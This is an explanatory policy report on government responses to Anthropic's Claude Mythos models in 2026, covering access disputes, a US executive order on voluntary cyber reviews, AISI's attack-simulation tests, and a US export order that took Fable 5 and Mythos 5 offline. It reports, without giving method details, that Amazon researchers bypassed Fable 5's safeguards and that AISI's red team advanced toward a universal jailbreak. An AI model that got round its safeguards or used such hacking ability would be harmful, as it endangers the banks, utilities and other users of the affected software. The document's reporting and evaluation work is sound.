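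When asked on 13 April whether the Treasury would work with Anthropic, Bessent answered "Of course, of course" and described the quarrel as a specific issue with the Pentagon. By the next day, the Treasury was seeking access to Mythos to look for flaws. When agencies asked whether they could use the model, the White House budget office told them it was looking into the matter, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). The president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, arranged to meet Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 17 April.

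The agencies' positions on 21 April, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described them, had little to do with who most needed the model.

| Agency | Role | Access to Mythos |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Electronic intelligence, within the Pentagon | Using it |
| CAISI | Tests AI models, within the Commerce Department | Reportedly testing it |
| Treasury | Oversees security of the financial sector | Negotiating |
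| CISA | Helps protect banks, power plants and other critical industries | None, although Anthropic had briefed it |

The NSA is part of the department that had blacklisted the company. CISA's exclusion is harder to explain. The agency had lost over a third of its staff, but Axios could not establish whether that was why it was excluded.

Some officials resented their position. One accused Anthropic of "fear tactics" and told Axios that the company was using Mythos to find "friendly ears in the government", adding "They're succeeding". The suspicion is reasonable, because a warning about a model's power also advertises it, and Anthropic badly needed allies in Washington. But the flaws were real, since maintainers had patched the ones Anthropic described. The same official accepted that the government had a duty to evaluate every leading model. The Treasury and the Energy Department, which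 help protect banks and the power grid, could use access to Mythos to find out where those industries were exposed.

### Security shares fall, then soar

Investors reacted to Mythos before Anthropic announced it. On 27 March, the day of the leak, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks fell about 5%, and Okta and Zscaler, two other security companies, fell about 6%, according to *CRWD, PANW, OKTA, ZS Stocks Tumble* (Kumaresan, 2026). Security stocks fell more sharply on 9 April, two days after the announcement. CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration* reports that Zscaler closed down 11.4%, CrowdStrike 7.5%, SentinelOne 5.4% and Palo Alto Networks 3.9%.

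The main market indexes rose that day, so these losses were slightly larger relative to the market. But Mythos can't account for all of them. A broker had downgraded Zscaler over weak demand and possible competition. Companies that mainly sell other kinds of software, such as Adobe and Intuit, fell too, and an index of software shares was down 3.1% that morning and nearly 26% since the start of the year, according to Reuters' *US software stocks fall as Anthropic’s new AI model revives disruption fears* (2026). Investors had worried for months that AI would replace such products. It would also be hard to choose a date for an event study, because one that began on 7 April would miss the reaction to the leak.

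The losses did not last. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks each gained more than 70% between April and the end of May, according to *Mythos rejuvenated the cybersecurity sector*. Investors seem to have decided that better AI hackers would make companies buy more protection. Analysts at the investment bank Stephens had suggested this on the day of the leak. Both companies were also Glasswing partners. Two months of gains cannot be attributed to one announcement, and an analyst at Jefferies thought that buyers had bid the shares up too quickly. Still, the first reaction was a poor guide to where prices would go, as it had been for Nvidia after DeepSeek-R1.

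Reports of the April sell-off concerned software companies and did not mention bank shares. Little evidence suggests that investors shared Bessent's worry about the banks.

### The order Trump postponed

The administration reportedly considered making government reviews of advanced models mandatory, then dropped the idea. By May it had drafted an executive order under which it would ask developers to give the government access to the most capable models up to 90 days before release. The 90-day figure comes from Politico, as cited in SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026).

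President Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but called off the signing that day, saying he "didn't like certain aspects of it". He mentioned the jobs AI development was creating and said he thought the order would make it harder for the United States to stay ahead of China, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). Several prominent technology executives had reportedly objected too. Their exact complaints are not public, so it is hard to say whether the executives persuaded Trump or merely agreed with him.

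He signed a narrower version in private on 2 June, 56 days after the Mythos announcement. It cut the early access period from 90 days to 30. Officials may also have felt pressed for time, because Anthropic had said on 28 May that it would release models of the same class to customers within weeks.

Mythos very probably caused this order. The order deals almost entirely with cybersecurity, the ability that made Mythos alarming. It also gives a leading role to the Treasury, which would be an odd choice for AI policy if banks had not been so worried. Mueller reports that Bessent helped shape the order and steered the administration away from a hands-off approach. Some of the order's contents predate Mythos. The national cyber strategy of March 2026 had already called for closer coordination between government and companies, and senators had introduced a bill for mandatory testing in September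 2025. But before Mythos, the administration had mostly been removing rules for AI developers.

### How the order works

The full text is in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the following process:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests that measures how good AI models are at hacking and related tasks. They also set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
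2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building passes the threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners.

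The 30-day period comes before the partners get the model, and so well before the public does. Under this process, agencies could have examined Mythos before Apple or Google used it, instead of negotiating for access afterwards. But 30 days is a maximum and the order sets no minimum, so a developer could give agencies only two days.

The threshold depends on what a model can do, so unlike the computation threshold in Biden's order, it would not miss a model just because training it took little computation. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train their models to pass and for hostile governments to learn what worries the NSA, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the threshold is sensible. Because the benchmark covers only cyber abilities, an unusual ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify a model.

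The order does not specify what happens if a test goes badly. It gives the government no new power to delay a release, and it states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials therefore cannot use that section to create a licensing system, but they keep their powers under other laws. Later in June, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's newest models, and Mueller reported that the resulting negotiations could delay the order's implementation.

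A second part of the order required the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software flaws within 30 days, with the NSA, CISA and any companies that wished to join. The clearinghouse would keep teams from duplicating each other's searches, check that reported flaws were real, decide which to fix first and help distribute the patches. This help was needed because Mythos had found flaws far faster than anyone was repairing them. However, the order gave the clearinghouse no power to make a software company fix anything.

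CISA also had to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered models where appropriate. These organisations usually have far smaller security teams than the five banks that Bessent and Powell had warned in person. The order provided little money. It directed the budget office to look for existing grants that could support AI tools for finding flaws, and the personnel office to expand hiring of cybersecurity specialists.

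### Is voluntary review enough?

The administration defends a voluntary system by arguing that American companies lead the world in AI because the government has not burdened them. The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), says the government should "partner with innovators – not stifle them". There is also a security argument for speed, because defenders need the best models too, and slow licensing could leave hospitals and utilities waiting for tools that would protect them.

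Developers may have their own reasons to take part. *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, a guide to the order by the law firm Morrison Foerster, mentions the chance to influence who becomes a trusted partner and to build credibility with national security agencies. The history of Mythos partly supports this view, since Anthropic briefed officials and restricted the model although no law required it to do either.

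But a voluntary system that worked with Anthropic in April may not work with a developer that is less worried about its own model or more worried about a rival's. Companies also have less reason to volunteer the more they have to hide. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, supported the order and said "I would go farther". His bill with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal would make the Energy Department run mandatory reviews of advanced AI systems. Two advocacy groups, the Alliance for Secure AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the order's approach to testing and asked Congress to make it compulsory.

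Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, complained in a letter to Bessent dated 3 June that he had "merely convened a meeting" with bank chiefs and requested access to Mythos while continuing to loosen bank supervision (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). The word "merely" was unfair by then, because Trump had signed the order the day before and the letter does not mention it. Her complaint about supervision is stronger, since the order places no new duties on banks.

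Warren's main example was a rule that two bank regulators had proposed in October 2025. It would let examiners act against a bank's unsafe practices only if these were "likely" to cause material financial harm. That test is hard to apply to the kind of flaw Mythos finds, because an examiner may know that a bank's software has a serious flaw, but nobody can easily estimate how likely an attack is if it has never happened before. Warren also objected to cuts in the number of bank examiners and wanted stronger rules on security testing and on banks' outside suppliers.

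The proposed rule was already six months old when Anthropic announced Mythos. Warren argued that the proposal was still going ahead despite the announcement, and she asked Bessent to explain by 16 June how much Mythos had affected the Treasury's guidance to the two regulators.

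## Testing Claude Mythos Preview outside the United States

AISI published its tests of Claude Mythos Preview on 13 April 2026. The European Commission asked for access that spring and did not get it. Most other governments relied on Anthropic's account, AISI's results and conversations with their banks. Britain could check Anthropic's claims for itself, but its advice to companies was much the same as other governments' advice. Its largest banks also had to wait for the model, as euro-zone banks did.

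### AISI's tests

AISI began with "capture-the-flag" tasks, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". On expert tasks, the hardest of four levels, Mythos succeeded 73% of the time, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. No model could complete tasks at that level before April 2025.

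These tasks test one skill at a time, while a real attack can involve dozens of steps across many machines. AISI also used a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The attack takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Ten attempts are too few to show how reliably Mythos can complete the attack, since three successes are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate of anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

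Mythos failed on a second network, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck on the network's ordinary computers, so the failure is weak evidence about whether it could attack the equipment.

AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it was inside, but said it "cannot say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended ones. The test networks had no defenders watching them and lacked security tools that real companies often have. The model was not penalized for setting off alarms, and the testers had told it to attack and given it access to the network. Its results were still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so an attacker with a larger token budget might do better.

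A month later AISI tested a newer version, which completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten, according to Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026). The rise from three to six on "The Last Ones" could easily be chance, but no model had completed "Cooling Tower" before. AISI had already raised its estimate of how fast AI's cyber abilities were growing, from doubling every eight months in November 2025 (almost threefold a year) to doubling every 4.7 months by February (nearly sixfold a year). The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend.

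### Better at exploiting flaws, perhaps not at finding them

An attacker has to find a flaw and then write an exploit, code that takes advantage of it. Anthropic said Mythos was a leap forward in both. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a research organisation's review of the public evidence, supports the claim about writing exploits but reaches no firm conclusion about finding flaws.

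The reviewers combined about fifteen exploit benchmarks into a single index. On this index, Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models equal, partly because both scored near the maximum on several benchmarks that had become too easy, and partly because some testers had used an early version of Mythos. Epoch AI identifies the version that completed "Cooling Tower" as the one Anthropic gave its partners on 7 April. If so, AISI's first results came from a weaker model than the one those companies were already using.

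The ability to find flaws is harder to measure because no public benchmark was difficult enough, so Epoch AI counted the serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations. These were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Mythos seems to explain the increase, but the free use Anthropic gave its partners also let them search much harder than before. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for an equally thorough search.

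Curl, a widely used data-transfer program, was a tougher test because its maintainers had reportedly already run several AI tools over its code. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI thinks Mythos's practical advantage is probably that it raises fewer false alarms than older models, since it can check a suspected flaw by trying to exploit it. That saves time for the people reviewing the results.

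These findings partly weaken the case for access, because a bank could have done much of the work of finding its own flaws with models already on sale. It still could not have measured itself against the best attacker. Many security specialists thought officials had overreacted. Isaac Evans, who runs the software security company Semgrep, described "a really big communication gap between practitioners and policymakers" in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026). But he too called the model a real technical advance.

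### The EU asks for the model

In April, Politico asked eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about Mythos. Only Germany's, the BSI, said it was in talks with Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The BSI had learned something about how the model worked but could not test it. By 11 May, the European Commission had met Anthropic four or five times without getting access, as Schaefer (2026) reports in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*.

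The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro zone's largest banks, started by collecting information. Supervisors planned to question banks through their regular contacts instead of summoning chief executives as Washington had, according to Reuters' *ECB to quiz bankers about risks of Anthropic's new AI model* (2026). They held calls with the banks' chief risk officers and, in late May, called the banks to a meeting about AI and cybersecurity.

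Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, was blunter. Its president, Joachim Nagel, said on 21 April that all relevant institutions should have the model "to avoid competitive distortions", according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026). Eight days later its chief supervisor, Michael Theurer, called for an official European request to Anthropic, "or rather the United States". *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says* (Canepa, 2026) quotes his argument that German banks understood the threat but could not test which of their weaknesses the model would find without access to it.

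Theurer had good reason to mention the United States. By the time euro-area finance ministers discussed Mythos on 4 May, the White House had spent weeks blocking Anthropic's proposal to give about 70 more organisations access, according to The Next Web's *Europe’s finance chiefs want Mythos access to defend their banks*. The administration worried about misuse and thought the access controls and monitoring needed for a larger group did not yet exist.

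Some regulators wanted quick access, but Switzerland's FINMA warned in April that giving banks the model immediately and widely could endanger the financial system, because banks might be unable to cope with all the flaws it found. This concern was reasonable, given how slowly Anthropic's partners were repairing flaws.

OpenAI then offered the EU access to its own model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who handles the company's relations with governments, made the offer in a letter to the Commission in May. OpenAI also promised security briefings with its engineers and said it was contacting national governments. The Commission welcomed the offer, which was useful to Europe. It was also good business for OpenAI, because the Commission was publicly complaining about OpenAI's main rival at the time.

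### A law without a hold on the model

The AI Act covers models like Mythos, but a developer's duties under it, such as notifying the Commission of a model that poses systemic risk, begin only when the developer places a model on the EU market. Laura Caroli, a researcher who helped draft the law, told Politico that the EU had been sidelined because Mythos was not on the market.

The gap may have been smaller than it looked. EU guidelines also count a company's internal use of a model as placing it on the market if that use is essential to a product or service in the EU or affects the rights of people there. The Commission said in April that it was examining the legal implications, but no public ruling on Mythos followed that spring.

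Even a favourable ruling would have had little force, because the Commission's AI Office could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026, a year after they began to apply. After that date, violations could bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher. In *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, LaCasse quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying that once those powers began, "we will ensure to receive, if needed, (Mythos) access". Until then, the AI Office had only a voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic had signed.

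A different EU body, the cybersecurity agency ENISA, eventually got access. Anthropic offered it the model after meeting the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May, but the EU first had to create a secure way of using it, as Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* explains. The two sides then spent months negotiating what ENISA could do with the model, and in June a US order stopped Anthropic from giving its newest models to foreigners. Regnier confirmed on 10 September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). That was 156 days after the original announcement. ENISA had already received OpenAI's latest models.

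The new enforcement powers probably did not prompt the offer, which came two months before they took effect. They may have helped conclude the negotiations, since Anthropic had more to lose from a dispute with the Commission after 2 August. But much of the delay had other causes, including the US order and Europe's lack of a secure place to run the model.

### British banks wait too

AISI's early access did not help British banks. The institute had measured the model's general ability on networks built for testing, but a bank needs to run the model on its own software to find the flaws there.

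In April, Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said that Anthropic "may have found a way to crack the whole cyber risk world open". British banks still did not have the model in late May. Bailey said Anthropic was willing to share it on a trial basis, but access had been "somewhat caught up in the process with the US administration", according to iTnews' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model*. He could not explain why the process differed between companies. *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* (Koopman, 2026) reports that White House officials signalled in mid-June that there was "zero chance" of a British exemption from the new limits on foreign access.

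Harriet Rees, a bank executive whom the finance ministry had appointed to promote AI in the industry, said that by 14 July very few banks in Britain had the model, and that most of those were branches of American banks (Seers, *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*). The head of one of the country's largest banks had said the week before that big British lenders did not know when they would get it. Anthropic said it had begun to provide Mythos 5 to organisations outside the United States, but did not name any British bank.

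Bailey also chaired the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the financial authorities of 24 countries and jurisdictions. At his request, Anthropic agreed to brief G20 finance ministries and central banks on the weaknesses Mythos was finding in the financial system, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is briefing the Financial Stability Board*. The Financial Times reported the plan on 18 May. Such a briefing could alert many countries to a flaw in software they all use, but it could not replace a search of each bank's own systems.

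Bailey argued that no country could protect its banks alone, because they were "all so heavily interconnected". On 31 August he told G20 finance ministers that cyber risk was the most immediate concern about frontier AI, and he called on governments to support the safe release of such models. Nearly five months after the announcement, the Financial Stability Board (2026) itself was still considering what steps it could take.

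### Canada, Asia and the June expansion

On 2 June Anthropic announced that it would extend Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, once each had met its security requirements. TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, citing the Financial Times, names 14 of the countries, including Canada, Japan, India, South Korea and seven EU members. The planned expansion therefore included organisations in the EU before any EU body had begun testing the model.

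Neither Britain nor Singapore appears among the 14, although the list was incomplete. Anthropic seems to have chosen organisations by how much damage an attack on their software could do. For most of them, it estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The company said the new group covered power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, sectors it had barely covered before. It did not mention banks, but a bank could benefit indirectly if one of its suppliers used Mythos to repair software the bank relied on.

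Meanwhile, Canada published guidance on frontier AI, and Singapore's cybersecurity agency issued an advisory on the risks of frontier models. *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), a letter of 7 July from the ECB's chief supervisor, Claudia Buch, recommended both documents to euro zone banks. It gave the banks until 31 October to submit plans for fixing flaws faster, monitoring their networks more closely and checking their technology suppliers. To free up staff, Buch postponed an annual questionnaire on technology risk from September to February.

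This was stricter than what other central banks did. Bailey called the ECB's warning "sensible" but said the Bank of England's approach was "not about issuing edicts", as Canepa reports in *ECB tells banks to bolster AI cyber defences*. He preferred to bring banks together to share what they knew about weaknesses. At the Federal Reserve, Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, spoke the same day about "a lighter supervisory and regulatory touch" for low-risk uses of AI. The ECB, whose banks had no access to Mythos, set the firmest deadline. It may have done so more because existing EU law on banks' digital resilience let it ask for the plans than because it was more alarmed.

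The advice hardly depended on access to the model. After testing Mythos, AISI recommended regular security updates, strong access controls, secure configuration and thorough logging, and all four are also in Buch's letter. AISI's tests added independent evidence that the threat was real, which other governments could use because AISI had published it.

### Whose fault was it?

Ieva Ilves, who advises Ukraine's digital ministry and a Finnish security company, argues in an article for CEPA, a Washington think tank, that Europe was largely responsible for its own exclusion. Ilves says a company that let Europeans use Mythos would risk scrutiny and fines under the AI Act, and that Europe had failed to build a testing body that companies and security agencies trusted. Ilves also says Washington no longer fully trusted its allies.

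Others think the problem was dependence on American decisions. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, objects that ENISA had to spend weeks asking a private American company for permission to examine a threat to Europe's infrastructure. The US government could then cut off access overnight, without Europe having a say. Members of the European Parliament made similar complaints, including Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, who said Europe could not claim strategic autonomy "if Washington decides which AI models we are allowed to see".

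Regulation is the weakest of these explanations. OpenAI offered the EU its model even though it was subject to the same AI Act and had signed the same code. British banks, which were outside the EU, also had to wait. Fear of the Act may have influenced Anthropic's choice of early partners, but the company has not said so.

The AI Office's lack of expertise better explains why Britain tested the model first. AISI had more than 100 technical staff, could pay above normal government rates and had tested at least 16 models, three of them before their public launch. The AI Office had over 125 staff, but it had struggled to hire specialists and had left important posts unfilled. Harry Law, a researcher at Cambridge, called the AI Office "an unknown quantity" and said AISI had "a proven track record". Anthropic may simply have gone to the testers it already knew.

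But expertise does not explain why British banks had to wait, which Bailey blamed on the American political process. AISI's record also did not guarantee it continued access. According to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*, neither ENISA nor AISI had received the next version, Mythos 5.1, by September, though the claim about AISI rests on one unnamed insider.

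The two camps nevertheless want similar things. Ilves calls for a secure European testing facility and a confidential route for testing sensitive models under the AI Act, and CEPS wants the AI Office to be able to run its own tests of models' hacking ability instead of trusting developers. The Commission and ENISA plan to have a secure testing platform ready by the end of 2026. The platform should make European testers more credible to companies, but it would not help if the US government again barred those companies from sharing a model.

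## The US order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without a licence. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Nolan reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) that the US government had never used export controls to stop a company from offering an AI model already in public use. The department withdrew the order after 18 days.

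Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ran on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had safeguards against misuse for hacking and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release.

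| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers have found a way round Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department's letter arrives at 5:21 pm, and both models are offline by about 10 pm |
| 23 June | A customer of Anthropic sues the government |
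| 26 June | The department lets more than 100 US organisations use Mythos 5; OpenAI limits the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request |
| 30 June | The department withdraws the order |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

### Three days from launch to shutdown

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, and its researchers had told Anthropic about the flaw first. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy mentioned the flaw to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Bessent. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

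The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened on 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 pm, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and would not explain the threat. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. A source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to resolve the issue. Amodei was arguing that the flaw was minor, and officials who wanted immediate action may well have taken that as a refusal.

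Anthropic and the government also disagree about the launch. Anthropic says the government explicitly approved Fable 5's release, while officials quoted in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) say the company failed to "honor" the executive order of 2 June. It is hard to see how Anthropic could have broken that order, since the order's review process was voluntary and did not exist yet.

Amazon's report explains why the government acted that week, but officials had already been considering export controls. In the preceding weeks, the administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that would get Mythos, and Anthropic had then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. The administration threatened Anthropic with export controls over it, although a source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had cut off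 the company's access without needing the threat. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls even before Fable 5's release.

### What an is-informed letter does

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick acted through an "is-informed" letter, a confidential notice telling one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation a new regulation normally needs. The Commerce Department had often used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Lutnick's letter covered foreign nationals everywhere, including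 Anthropic's foreign employees in San Francisco, and threatened criminal and civil penalties.

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter:

- *Emerging technology.* The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.
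- *Foreign military intelligence.* The department's regulations let it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Neither ground fits the order well. Under the 2018 act, agencies identify emerging technologies by consulting each other and giving public notice, and it is unclear whether the department followed that process. The military intelligence rule concerns particular countries, so it does not obviously justify cutting off a Canadian programmer or a British hospital.

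It is also doubtful whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. A user abroad sends Fable 5 a question and receives an answer, while the model's weights stay on servers run by Anthropic or its cloud providers. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote use of cloud software was not an export if it transferred no technology or source code. Companies had relied on those opinions for years, and the department still had them on its website when Lutnick sent his letter. In January 2026, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked the power to control it.

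Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the department's legal framework plausible on its face. Export rules define "technology" as information needed to develop or use controlled items, and a model's answers about cyberattacks might sometimes qualify. But the letter restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular kinds of answers.

Another possible argument is that a foreign company could copy some of a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek of doing this. Harvard Law Review finds this argument unconvincing because the rules already exempt a similar case. Giving a foreigner in the United States a program's machine-readable code does not count as an export, even though a skilled person can, with a lot of work, reconstruct the source code from it.

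Restricting access by nationality was also a poor way to keep dangerous answers from reaching foreigners. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* notes that users can easily disguise their location, and that the order did not stop an American from forwarding the model's answers to a foreigner.

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for managing legal cases, sued the government in Washington. Its developers in Canada had lost access to Fable 5, which the company was building into its products. TechRadar's *Way out of line* reports Legion's argument that no existing export classification covered models hosted in the cloud. Legion dropped the case once access returned, so the judge never decided whether the order was lawful. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes Legion's lawyer, Diana Shutzer, as warning that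 other companies building on American AI still face "the same threat of arbitrary disruption".

### What evidence did the government have?

The public evidence for the order is thin. Officials had Amazon's report and the other companies' calls. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that officials also suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Their reasons are unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the suspicion with the company. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details and the government had provided only verbal evidence of a flaw.

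Anthropic then tried to reproduce Amazon's results with other models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could match them. If so, an attacker would have gained almost nothing from Amazon's method, and taking Fable 5 offline removed little danger. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion. But Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report.

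The UK's AISI had a better reason for concern. On launch day, the head of its red team, which tries to break models' safeguards, said it had made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). A universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities at once. Three days later, Anthropic said no tester had yet found one, which is compatible with AISI's claim of progress. There is no good evidence that AISI's work influenced the order.

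On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked which tests the department had relied on, who had run them and whether it had judged other models by the same standard. Under a testing regime, most of these questions would have had answers before any model went offline.

| What a testing regime would require | What was public about the June order |
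|---|---|
| A danger threshold set in advance | None; agencies were still developing the classified benchmark |
| Documented tests by qualified evaluators | The US government and AISI had helped test the safeguards before launch, but the order came after a report from Amazon |
| The same tests for competing models | An official said no other model reached Mythos's level; the department published no comparison |
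| Evidence for the developer and time to respond | Verbal evidence and, by Anthropic's account, 90 minutes |
| Conditions for lifting a restriction | None when the order was issued |

A government that learns of a serious danger can't always wait for a full evaluation, which could justify a short emergency suspension while testers check the evidence. CAISI examined both the original and the improved safeguards during the shutdown. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that summary is accurate, a few days of testing beforehand might have made the order unnecessary.

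Anthropic has since proposed a scale for scoring such flaws and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale rates a bypass on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easily others could discover it. Anthropic says Amazon's method would score low on at least the first two. A shared scale would help officials compare reports, but the companies developing this one sell models, and it does not specify what score should lead a government to intervene.

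### Was the order justified?

The government argued that a model with Mythos's abilities needed dependable safeguards and that Anthropic had not taken a failure seriously enough. Lutnick's letter said the models might reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Sacks said the bypass could make a cyberweapon usable and called the order a reluctant last resort. This argument depends heavily on how much the bypass unlocked, and the government has not published evidence contradicting Anthropic's tests.

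Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block releases. Earlier in June, Amodei had called for such a power for cases where outside assessments found that a model posed unacceptable risks, along with protections against political favouritism. After the order, the company said Congress should create a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It also argued that no developer can make safeguards impossible to bypass, so recalling models for every narrow flaw would stop nearly all new releases.

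Many security specialists agreed that the order did more harm than good. Executives from companies including Adobe and Google wrote to the administration asking it to lift the order, which they said had "taken the best models away from defenders" (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*).

Some critics saw the order as retaliation for Anthropic's refusal to accept the Pentagon's contract terms earlier in the year. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave that view some support when he celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the order "simply cartoonish" and could not tell whether the motive was hostility to Anthropic or extreme caution about national security.

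A White House official said the Pentagon dispute was completely unrelated to the order. The government's request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests that its concern about hacking was real, and a government trying to punish Anthropic would probably not have lifted the order so quickly. But mutual distrust probably made officials less willing to accept Anthropic's reassurances, and the request to OpenAI was much gentler than the order to Anthropic.

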